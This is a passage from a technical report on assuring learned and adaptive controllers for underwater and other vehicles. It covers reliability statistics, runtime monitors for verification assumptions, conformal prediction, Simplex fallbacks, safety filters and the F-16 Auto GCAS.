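Ten runs in one tank on one afternoon with one battery are not independent, because whatever made the first run easy probably made the others easy too. The formula also assumes that the vehicle, the controller and the mix of conditions are the same in the missions as in the tests.

A software update breaks that assumption. An engineer can reasonably argue that a change to a data-logging routine does not affect the control law, so the old evidence still applies. Retraining a network can change its commands in every state, so the count should restart at zero unless other evidence links the two versions.

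Learning in operation breaks both assumptions, because the weights in the tenth run depend on the first nine and each run tests a different controller. Resetting the weights before every run makes the count valid again, but only for missions of the tested length. A hundred half-hour trials without a failure would put an upper bound of 3% on the failure probability per half-hour mission. They would not reveal the slow drift that Rohrs and colleagues described, which might take 33 hours to destabilise the vehicle.

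### Losses of underwater vehicles

Autosub, a British research AUV, completed 240 missions between 1996 and 2000 without a permanent loss, though on the last it hit a cliff and remained under an overhang until another vehicle retrieved it. The formula puts the limit on the probability of loss at 1.2% per mission. In *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001) reviewed the fault records and judged that seven of the missions, or 2.9%, would probably have ended in a loss under ice, where nobody could have recovered the vehicle. This is more than twice the limit, but the two figures are compatible because the limit applies to open water. Anyone who used it to plan a mission under ice would have underestimated the risk.

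The vehicle also changed over the four years, as the team altered 30% to 40% of its embedded real-time software. In the last group of missions, which introduced a new system for releasing a recovery float, faults rose from about 0.13 to 0.58 per mission. The float system caused several of these faults, but collisions with the seabed also contributed to the increase. Over the whole period, human error was the most common type of fault, and few faults involved the vehicle's autonomy.

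Griffiths and colleagues estimated Autosub's chance of surviving a 2001 campaign, which included ten missions under Antarctic ice, at 64%. It survived, despite hitting an iceberg. For Autosub3's later missions beneath an Antarctic glacier, eight experts judged how likely each of 63 past faults and incidents was to lead to a loss (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*). Such estimates rely heavily on judgement because losses are too rare for statistics alone.

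Two larger records cover underwater gliders, AUVs that travel by changing their buoyancy and gliding on wings. *Spray Underwater Glider Operations* (Rudnick, Davis and Sherman, 2016) describes a fleet run mostly by its developers. *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) uses data collected from 12 European laboratories that had bought their gliders.

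| | Spray fleet | European laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 297 | 205 |
| Total time at sea | 77 years | 16 years |
| Gliders lost | 9 | 10 |
| Losses per year at sea | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The fivefold difference is probably due more to the operators and locations than to the gliders. Five of the European losses were in polar waters, where rescue is difficult, and the Spray figures exclude missions shorter than five days. Change was risky here too. Two of the Spray fleet's last three losses happened while the team was trying new sensors or code, and one of the lost gliders was on its first mission.

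These vehicles used conventional control, so the records provide a baseline for learned controllers. To show with 95% confidence that gliders with a learned controller are lost no more than 0.12 times a year each, operators would need a combined total of about 25 years at sea without a loss. A fleet as active as the one in the 2025 hurricane campaign could realistically reach that total in under two and a half years. However, leaks were the most common reason for aborting a mission in the European data, and a learned controller could double control failures without much effect on total losses, so operators would need to record control failures separately.

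### Waymo's driverless miles

Cars provide far more data. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, analysed 271 million driverless miles and found 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance would shift a count of 185 by only about 15% either way. The choice of human benchmark is a larger source of doubt, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, cautions that the results depend on the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human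 drivers.

This is strong evidence that a vehicle that relies on machine learning can be safer than human drivers where it operates. But Waymo's record covers a whole driving system, including its sensors, its predictions of what other road users will do and its choice of route and speed, so it isn't evidence about whether an adaptive control loop would keep an AUV safe in a changing current.

Even for cars, a good average safety record can hide a dangerous condition. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. A video had also shown one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles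 behind them. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year.

The ban is compatible with the 82% figure. Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Construction zones are a small part of any freeway network, and a count of injury crashes leaves out cars that enter a closed lane and hit nobody.

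## Monitors that detect when a controller leaves its verified conditions

Test records and proofs apply only to the conditions that were tested or assumed, and an AUV has nobody on board to notice when those conditions change. A runtime monitor is software that can detect some of these changes. On a depth-holding AUV, it could check whether the current exceeds the limit assumed in a proof, whether sensor readings are unlike any in the training data, and whether network weights keep changing when they should have settled. It could also watch for a descent that will soon bring the vehicle too close to the bottom.

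These signs point to different problems. Unfamiliar readings may be harmless, and a vehicle can hit the bottom while every reading looks familiar. A network can settle on bad weights, so settled weights don't show that the controller is sound. If an assumption is broken, the guarantee no longer holds, but the vehicle may not be in danger. A forecast of the descent directly concerns the accident, but it depends on a plant model that is most likely to be wrong just after something has broken.

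### Watching a network learn

NASA's NF-15B project, whose neural network made the aircraft harder to fly in some test flights, also led to tools for monitoring such networks. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tried two of these tools on F-15 simulator data in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, using an earlier network design than the one in those flights.

One tool, a novelty detector, checks whether the network's data resemble data from normal flight. It transforms the normal data and encloses them in the smallest possible sphere. The transformation lets the boundary follow an irregular shape in the original data. Points outside the boundary count as novel. Liu and colleagues fitted the boundary to 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal flight, then simulated a stabilator stuck at 3 degrees and an aileron with half its surface missing. The novelty score jumped at both failures,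 and it rose further for the damaged aileron.

An engineer has to choose how far outside the boundary a point may fall before it triggers an alarm. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and 40 seconds of flight can't include many manoeuvres or much turbulence, so the detector might also flag ordinary flying as novel. They propose using the detector as a filter to keep abnormal data out of the network. This conflicts with the purpose of adaptation, because the network has to learn from the abnormal data that a damaged aircraft produces.

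The other tool monitors convergence by computing four functions, modelled on Lyapunov functions, that measure how well the network represents the data it is learning. Their values spiked when the stabilator stuck and returned close to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer to fall with the damaged aileron. Liu and colleagues place little confidence in the network's output until the values fall.

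Falling values on a convergence monitor show only that the network has fitted its data. In the NF-15B flights, the roll errors stayed too small to trigger learning even while the aircraft oscillated, so a convergence monitor on the roll axis might have shown nothing wrong.

In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann present a Bayesian tool that estimates how far the network's output may be from the correct value. The tool uses the training history to work out which network weights are plausible, then turns the resulting spread into an interval that should contain the correct output with 95% probability. In simulation, the interval widened when a control surface stuck, and became very wide in a case close to the limit of stability. When Gupta, Guenther and colleagues applied the tool to a later network in a simulated canard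 failure, the interval widened at the failure, then narrowed as the network adapted. The 95% figure assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful just after a control surface fails.

### Checking the assumptions of a proof

None of these tools shows whether a safety proof still applies. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) monitor the proof's assumptions. Their example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline with side-looking sonar. It counts as safe at a given moment if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. A frozen policy issues a steering command every two seconds.

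Reachability analysis had proved the policy safe under two assumptions. The vehicle's distance from the pipe and its heading had to lie in a region the analysis had covered, and its motion and sensor readings had to fit the plant model within set bounds. The vehicle can't directly observe whether either assumption holds, so each needs a monitor that estimates the probability that it does.

The region monitor uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the vehicle's distance and heading, moves each guess according to the plant model, and gives more weight to guesses that match the sensor readings. The monitor's output is the share of the weight inside the verified region. The model monitor checks whether any permitted parameter values could explain the last four observations. The team multiplied the two outputs. If the vehicle is in the region with probability 0.9 and the model fits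 with probability 0.8, the probability that both hold is 0.72, provided that the assumptions fail independently.

The team ran 194 simulations. Each began with the vehicle 12 to 22 metres from the pipe and heading towards it, so the vehicle had to turn sharply to stay more than 10 metres away. In about a third of the runs, a fin jammed and limited the turn.

| Monitor | Area under the curve | Average calibration error | Worst overconfidence |
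|---|---|---|---|
| Verified region alone | 0.796 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Model fit alone | 0.659 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product of the two | 0.821 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.807 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a monitor gives a higher value to a randomly chosen safe moment than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The product scored higher than both single monitors, but only 0.025 higher than the region monitor, and the scores varied by about 0.01 when the team split the data differently.

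The Bayesian estimate did much better, but it needs recordings in which both monitors ran together and someone knows whether the assumptions held. These are easy to get from a simulator but hard to get at sea. The estimate's score may also be too high. The team tuned each monitor on a random half of the data and tested it on the rest. If they split the data by moment rather than by run, the test data included moments nearly identical to those used for tuning.

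When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so a broken assumption was a good warning of danger. If the proof had covered a much smaller region than the vehicle could safely operate in, most alarms would have been false.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating the assumptions as independent is conservative unless they fail for a common reason. The opposite is true for a product of their probabilities. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time, the product is 0.81. That is too low if they always fail together, because both then hold 90% of the time, and the monitor raises false alarms. If they never fail together, both hold only 80% of the time, so 0.81 is slightly too high.

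### Calibration and the cost of overconfidence

A monitor is well calibrated if the moments it rates at 0.9 turn out to be safe 90% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues measured calibration by sorting the outputs into ten bins and comparing the average output in each bin with the actual rate of safety. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.95 at 100 moments, of which 75 turn out to be safe. An operator relying on it would expect five unsafe moments and get 25. In the table, the average calibration error is the average gap over all bins, and the worst overconfidence is the largest amount by which a bin's average output exceeds its actual rate of safety.

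The team corrected each monitor with Platt scaling, which converts the output to odds, raises the odds to a power and multiplies the result by a constant. The team fitted the power and the constant to recorded data. For example, an output of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. If the fitted power is one half and the constant is 1, the odds become 7 to 1 and the output drops to 0.875.

Missing a danger usually costs more than a false alarm, so the team also tried a fit that gave four times as much weight to cases where the assumption had failed. In a situation where the assumption really holds 90% of the time, the best output under that weighting is

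0.2 · 0.9 / (0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1) = 0.69

This removed the product's overconfidence, but its average calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. The area under the curve hardly changed, because the monitor still ranked the moments in much the same order. An operator who aborts whenever the output falls below 0.5 would abort more often without having better information.

If the assumptions are enough to ensure safety, the vehicle is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. A monitor that never overstates the probability that the assumptions hold therefore never overstates the probability that the vehicle is safe.

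### Autoware's controller

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) uses yes-or-no checks instead of probabilities. The controller it examines is part of Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars, and is not learned. It steers towards a point ahead on the planned path and controls speed with a PID law.

Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified vehicle model stays close to its path and can reach a target point within chosen tolerances for position and speed. The proof carries over to Autoware only while its behaviour satisfies the model's conditions. A script checked those conditions in recordings of simulated drives through Tokyo's Shinjuku district, divided into stretches that each ended at a target point. These are the results with tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 metres per second:

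| Outcome | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions met, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conditions broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting state outside the proof | 9.4% | 11.2% |

Every stretch that met all the conditions reached its target, with these and all the other tolerances Ishii tried. Stretches that broke a condition but still reached the target would have caused false alarms. The share of false alarms depends on the tolerances. When Ishii allowed a speed error of 3.2 metres per second, three quarters of all alarms in the simple simulator were false.

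The absence of missed targets is encouraging, but many stretches overlap, so they are not independent tests. The results also exclude 7 of the 163 drives in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one, because planning or control failures left them without a recording. Ishii ran the checks after each drive and counted violations anywhere in a stretch. The study therefore supports the choice of conditions to monitor but does not show how early an alarm would come.

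### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a monitor a guaranteed upper limit on its false-alarm rate from a modest amount of data. Suppose an AUV's plant model predicts its depth one second ahead. An engineer measures the prediction error once on each of 19 normal dives, and the largest error is 6 cm. If the next dive is like the others, each of the 20 errors, including the new one, is equally likely to be the largest. An alarm that sounds when the error exceeds 6 cm therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 20, or 5%, whatever the distribution of the errors.

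The same ranking gives each new error a p-value, which is the share of recorded errors at least as large. If four of the 19 recorded errors are 4 cm or more, a new error of 4 cm has a p-value of 4/19, or 0.21. A low p-value means the new error is unusually large.

The guarantee covers only one check, so a monitor that repeated the check every second could raise 180 false alarms an hour. The normal level of a score can also change during a task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) deals with this in robots by calibrating a time-varying threshold on successful runs. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines a prediction model, a comparison with the most similar past cases, and conformal prediction.

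### Thruster faults on a BlueROV2

*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal prediction to check a fault detector on a simulated BlueROV2 with six thrusters. The detector is a neural network that takes as input each thruster's command and rotation speed and the commanded change of heading. It classifies the thrusters into one of 22 conditions: all working, a weak vertical thruster, or one of the four horizontal thrusters at one of five levels of weakness.

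Another network maps the readings to points so that readings from the same condition lie close together. The score for a condition is the distance from a point to that condition's centre divided by the distance to the nearest other centre. Comparing each score with recorded scores gives a p-value for each condition. "Credibility" is the p-value of the condition that the detector chose, and "confidence" is 1 minus the highest p-value among the others.

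If the chosen fault has a p-value of 0.60 and the next best has 0.04, credibility is 0.60 and confidence is 0.96. A reading unlike anything in the data might give p-values of 0.02 and 0.01. Confidence would then be 0.99, and only the low credibility of 0.02 would indicate a problem. The software combines the two numbers and rejects the detector's output if the result is too low.

The team tested the system on 60 missions with weakened thrusters and sharper turns than in the training data. They report that recall rose from 84.05% to 98.37%, with 12.54% of outputs rejected. This sounds as if the monitor helped to find many more faults. But the published figures fit together only if 98.37% is the share of the detector's correct outputs that the monitor accepted, while 84.05% is the share of all outputs that were correct. The effect of the monitor can be worked out from these figures:

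| Share of all outputs | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 84.05% | 82.68% |
| Wrong and accepted | 15.95% | 4.78% |
| Rejected | – | 12.54% |

On this reading, the monitor removed about 70% of the wrong outputs and very few correct ones. This helps because a wrong output could make the software shut down a healthy thruster. The monitor can only accept or reject the detector's choice, so it found no extra faults. The software treats a rejected output as normal operation, so rejecting a correct output delays the response to a real fault.

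The software took 2.42 seconds on average to respond to a fault. It responded to severe faults in about 1.4 to 2.1 seconds, and its slowest response, 8.37 seconds, was to a thruster that still had 86.5% of its normal efficiency. The vehicle failed to finish 27 of the 60 missions without the fault response and 6 with it. All six failures involved a rear thruster at 41% efficiency. The software had responded to that fault within about two seconds, so faster detection would probably not have prevented the failures.

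### When the monitor's own guarantee fails

Conformal prediction requires new readings to resemble the calibration data, but a monitor is most useful when conditions have changed. In the BlueROV2 study, the detector was 93% accurate on the calibration data and 84% on the missions with sharper turns. Stojcsics and colleagues shuffled the individual readings before setting aside a fifth of them for calibration, so the calibration and training readings often came from the same runs. Setting aside whole runs would have been a harder and more realistic test.

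*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two remedies. Robust conformal prediction keeps its guarantee if the new data stay within a set statistical distance of the calibration data. An engineer would have to choose this distance without knowing what the next fault will look like. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts its margin as results arrive and can accommodate any shift, but its guarantee is slightly weaker. Its accuracy also holds only over the long run, so a vehicle might hit the seabed during the first few errors after a change.

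If the controller keeps learning in operation, a shift can occur even when the water hasn't changed, because errors recorded with the old weights may no longer be a fair comparison for new ones.

### Testing a barrier function during a mission

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the false alarms that build up when a monitor repeats a test many times. Its monitor tracks a learned barrier function B that is at least 1 in unsafe states and should be low in safe ones, unlike h, which is negative in unsafe states. If B never rises on average from one step to the next, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most B's starting value. Poor training or a change in the vehicle's surroundings can make B rise on average, so the monitor tests for this during each run.

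The test works like a series of bets that B will rise. The gambler's capital, M, starts at 1 and changes at each step:

M ← M · (1 + λ · change in B)

The monitor sets the size of the bet, λ, from earlier changes in B. If B does not rise on average, M cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to at most 5%, however often it checks, the monitor raises the alarm when M reaches 20.

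Cao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states in a system with a valid barrier function. No starting state had a false-alarm rate above 0.9%. They also simulated a system with an invalid barrier function, using an alarm threshold that starts higher and falls to 20. The system's state left the safe set in 43% of runs, and stopping at the alarm would have prevented just under half of these exits.

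The monitor can miss an exit because the bet is capped at 1/B to keep M from becoming negative. When B climbs steadily, M therefore grows by at most the same factor as B. If B climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1 at the edge of the safe set, M reaches at most 10, and the system becomes unsafe without an alarm.

An alarm can also be correct when the system is not close to danger. In another system, an added disturbance made the barrier function invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never left the safe set. An operator would probably regard these as false alarms, even though the monitor had correctly detected that the certificate no longer held.

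Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm with injected faults. The arm left its permitted workspace in 46% of runs. Stopping it when the alarm sounded reduced this to 22% with a constant threshold, 36% with a threshold that started higher, and 11% with one that started lower. The lower starting threshold raised the limit on the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 27%. Even then, the arm sometimes left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm.

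The false-alarm guarantee applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 dives below 5%, an operator could allow 0.05% per dive, but the monitor would then raise an alarm only when M reached 2,000 instead of 20. Cao and colleagues kept the policy fixed during each run, but the test uses only the observed values of B, so it could probably also monitor a controller that learns in operation.

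### False alarms and delay

Because serious faults are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one mission in 100 has a serious fault, and a monitor detects 95% of these faults but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other missions. Over 10,000 missions, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. An AUV that surfaced at every alarm would abandon many missions needlessly, and its operators might start to ignore the monitor.

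In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu reduce false alarms by accounting for how long errors last. Their monitor for the runway-centreline tracker can tolerate a heading estimate outside ±10 degrees for less than two seconds, because the steering controller counteracts such short errors. Another rule allows no more than three of these errors in 20 seconds.

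To avoid an alarm for every spot of dirt on the camera lens, the monitor compares the spot's position with a map of the areas where dirt caused failures in simulation, and checks whether the obstruction persists. He et al. give no measured false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much these checks help.

Waiting to see whether a problem persists also delays the alarm. An AUV descending at 0.2 metres per second covers the last 50 cm above the seabed in 2.5 seconds, which is about the average response time in the BlueROV2 study. If the monitor waited another two seconds, the vehicle would hit the bottom before the alarm. A designer could shorten the wait and accept more false alarms, or keep the vehicle higher. The vehicle would need about 1.7 metres of clearance to allow for the slowest response in that study, 8.37 seconds, plus the distance it takes to stop.

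## Fallback controllers and safety filters

An alarm is useful only if something acts on it in time, and on an AUV the response usually has to come from an onboard mechanism. Engineers mainly use fallback controllers, which take over from the learned controller, and safety filters, which correct its commands. Neither requires a proof about the network, so both suit controllers that learn in operation. The safety argument then depends on the fallback or filter, the plant model it relies on, and the sensors and thrusters.

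### The Simplex arrangement

The standard fallback design, called Simplex, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler trusted controller, and a decision module that chooses which one commands the vehicle. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original purpose of Simplex was to test new controllers and install updates on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the layer that protects a learned system in operation from failures that testing and verification could not rule out.

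The trusted controller has to work differently from the learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that replicated components are still vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned software. Two networks trained in the same inaccurate simulator, for example, would probably misjudge the same water current.

The decision module has to switch while the fallback can still recover, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Suppose an AUV is heading for a rock face at 1.5 metres per second. The sensors, software and thrusters take 1 second to respond, and the vehicle then brakes at 0.3 m/s². The distance it needs is

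v · t + v² / (2a) = 1.5 · 1 + 1.5² / (2 · 0.3) = 1.5 + 3.75 = 5.25 m

so the module has to switch at least 5.25 m from the rock, before any margin for error. At half the speed, 1.7 m would be enough.

The stopping distance of 5.25 m assumes that the vehicle keeps a constant speed during the one-second delay, but a faulty controller might be accelerating. Accelerating at 0.3 m/s² during the delay would increase the distance to 7.05 m. A following current of 0.3 m/s would instead increase it to 7.2 m, and a weak thruster that cuts braking to 0.2 m/s² would increase it to 7.1 m. With all three together, the vehicle would need 13 m.

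For more complicated motion, engineers calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the fallback will return the vehicle to its target. In the simple case of the depth-holding BlueROV2, with the mass and gains used earlier, a vehicle whose energy function is below 2.5 joules never strays more than 50 cm from its target depth. A fallback with proportional and derivative terms can therefore safely take over a vehicle that is 30 cm off if it is moving vertically at less than 0.35 metres per second.

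A cautious proof gives a small safe region, so the module interrupts the learned controller even when the vehicle is in no danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for mobile robots by providing several fallback controllers in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their software constructs a safe region for the current conditions and can switch between fallbacks during a recovery. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

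The module also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows once the system is safe and stable. If one threshold governed both switches, control could alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which can destabilise a vehicle even when each controller is stable on its own. An engineer might set the module to switch to the fallback at 5.25 m but return control only beyond 8 m, once the vehicle has been steady for ten seconds.

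If a PID fallback takes over with its integral term at zero, the BlueROV2 in the earlier example will rise while the term builds up to the 4.9 newtons needed to hold it down. Starting the term at the learned controller's last thrust would avoid this, but that thrust may be the faulty command that caused the switch. The average thrust over the previous minute would probably be a safer starting value.

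### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes only its unsafe commands. It uses the barrier condition from the stability proofs and solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise |u − u_learned|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Suppose a vehicle is 5 m above the seabed and must stay at least 2 m above it, so h = 3 m. With α = 0.5 per second, the maximum permitted descent speed is 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 m/s. If the learned controller commands a descent at 2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.5 m/s, but it leaves a command of 1.2 m/s unchanged. At an altitude of 3 m, the limit is 0.5 m/s.

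When the vehicle has only one command, the filter acts as a speed limit that gets lower near the bottom. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) describes a surface vessel with two commands, rudder and thrust. Some combinations of the two are unsafe, and the filter replaces each of these with the closest safe one.

A filter usually disrupts a mission less than a switch does, but Jäger and colleagues note that it can introduce chattering, which would wear an AUV's thrusters. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) write in *CBF-RL* that a policy trained without a filter can also behave too conservatively when one is added. They filtered the actions during training, and a humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Keeping the filter during deployment too would be better for assurance, because an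 engineer can check it without understanding the network.

When the filter weakens a command from a controller that learns in operation, the vehicle responds less than it would have to the original command, and the learning rule may raise the controller's gains to compensate. The X-15's adaptive system had this problem when its control surfaces saturated. Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the learning rule the filtered command.

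### Actuator limits, model error and delay

The filter in the example assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. If it can brake at only 0.3 m/s², as in the rock-face example, the permitted speed is too high:

| Altitude | Speed the filter permits | Greatest speed from which the vehicle can stop at 2 m | The same, with a 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.50 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 1.07 m/s |
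| 4 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.10 m/s | 0.84 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.53 m/s |

At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle needs 5.25 m to stop, but the seabed is only 5 m away, so it would hit the bottom at about 0.4 metres per second even though the filter had approved its speed. The filter's speed limit is adequate at 3 m above the seabed but too high at 5 m, where an engineer might not think to look for an error.

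A smaller α makes the filter act earlier. If there is no delay, following the speed limit from 5 m requires a deceleration of α² · 3. For this vehicle, α can therefore be at most 0.32 per second, which gives a speed limit of 0.95 metres per second at 5 m.

But a smaller α makes the filter more sensitive to errors in the plant model. Suppose an unmodelled current carries the vehicle down at 0.2 metres per second while the learned controller keeps commanding a descent. The vehicle settles where the filter's correction balances the current, at h = −0.2/α. That is 40 cm below the minimum altitude when α = 0.5 and 63 cm below when α = 0.32. An engineer who can bound the current can subtract the bound from the permitted descent speed, which restores the guarantee for currents within that bound.

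Sensing delay makes h out of date. At 1.5 metres per second, a vehicle with a one-second-old reading of 5 m is already at 3.5 m, where the filter should permit only half that speed. If no command within the thrusters' limits satisfies the condition, the optimisation has no solution, so a filtered controller still needs a fallback.

A safety filter enforces only the limits its designers included. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports violations of the constraints its barriers cover separately from violations of all constraints, because in some tasks the barriers do not cover every constraint. On an AUV inspecting a ship, a filter designed only to avoid the seabed could push the vehicle up into the hull.

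### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best operational evidence for automatic takeover comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, which protects against human error. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, if the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. This is close to Simplex, with the pilot in place of the unverified controller.

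The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until the last moment to act, so it must accurately predict how much height the recovery will take.

Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights in development testing without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability would be 0.18% per recovery. Treating each flight as a single trial gives a limit of 2.9% per flight, which is the safer figure because recoveries on the same flight are not independent.

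Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because its count is older. It also says that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The saves alone can't confirm this claimed capability because they don't include the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

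Use of Auto GCAS is still growing. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin will supply a crash-prevention system for Israeli F-16s.

This record would be difficult to match with an AUV. An F-16 has a terrain map, satellite positioning and one recovery manoeuvre that works almost everywhere because there is normally open sky above the aircraft. Many AUVs survey unmapped seabeds, satellite signals don't reach them underwater, and there may be ice or a ship overhead.

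### Taxiing with a deliberately faulty network

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, has tested the same idea on a learned component. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system, in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, as in NASA's centreline tracker. The team deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and was tested at 4 p.m., and another learned only from afternoon images and was tested at noon.

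Three conventional monitors estimated the same position independently. The preferred one added up GPS velocity measurements, the second detected the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third used inertial measurements when the other two were unavailable. The software chose the estimate with the highest confidence and predicted where the aircraft would stop. It could then let the aircraft continue, slow it or halt it.

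The command to slow down shortens the aircraft's stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps the system decide when to resume after slowing or halting.

Cofer's slides show the monitors intervening to keep the aircraft safe with both faulty networks, but they don't report the number of runs, the failure rate or the number of unnecessary stops. Using networks known to be faulty was still a good way to test the monitors, because a good network might not have required them to intervene.

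*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) used the same tactic with an undertrained driving policy. The policy alone averaged 7 to 28.6 collisions per run across four traffic scenarios, and adding a barrier filter reduced this to zero in all four. Each scenario had five 30-second runs, so the chance of a collision in a run could still be as high as 14% (95% upper confidence limit, pooling all 20 runs).

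*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later Collins demonstration in which a test aircraft avoided another aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup each produced a plan, and the software predicted and assessed both before choosing one. Checking the backup's plan usefully adds to basic Simplex, which relies on the fallback being safe whenever the module switches to it.

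### A safety filter on a river

Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, put a barrier filter on teams of four or eight uncrewed boats that had to reach simulated swimmers in a 100 by 60 m area. On each boat, a small frozen network proposed a speed and heading, other software added right-of-way rules, and the filter overrode the result if a collision was imminent. The filter's safe set required boats to stay at least 13 m apart.

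The boats didn't collide, but they often came much closer than 13 m. In 13 of the 14 trial runs, at least two boats came within 8 m of each other. There were 51 such encounters, 11 of them closer than 4 m. Seven runs used the learned networks and seven used a hand-designed rule instead. The learned teams had 21 of the encounters and the hand-designed teams had 30, so the learned networks were not the main cause.

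The plant model was probably inaccurate, because it treats a boat as able to change speed instantly and leaves out the river's currents. But the filter was very cautious in assuming that any other vessel might turn towards the boat at full speed. The 13 m limit evidently left enough room for the model's errors, although the barrier guarantee did not hold. Gonzalez and colleagues did not run the boats without the filter, so the trial doesn't show how many collisions it prevented.

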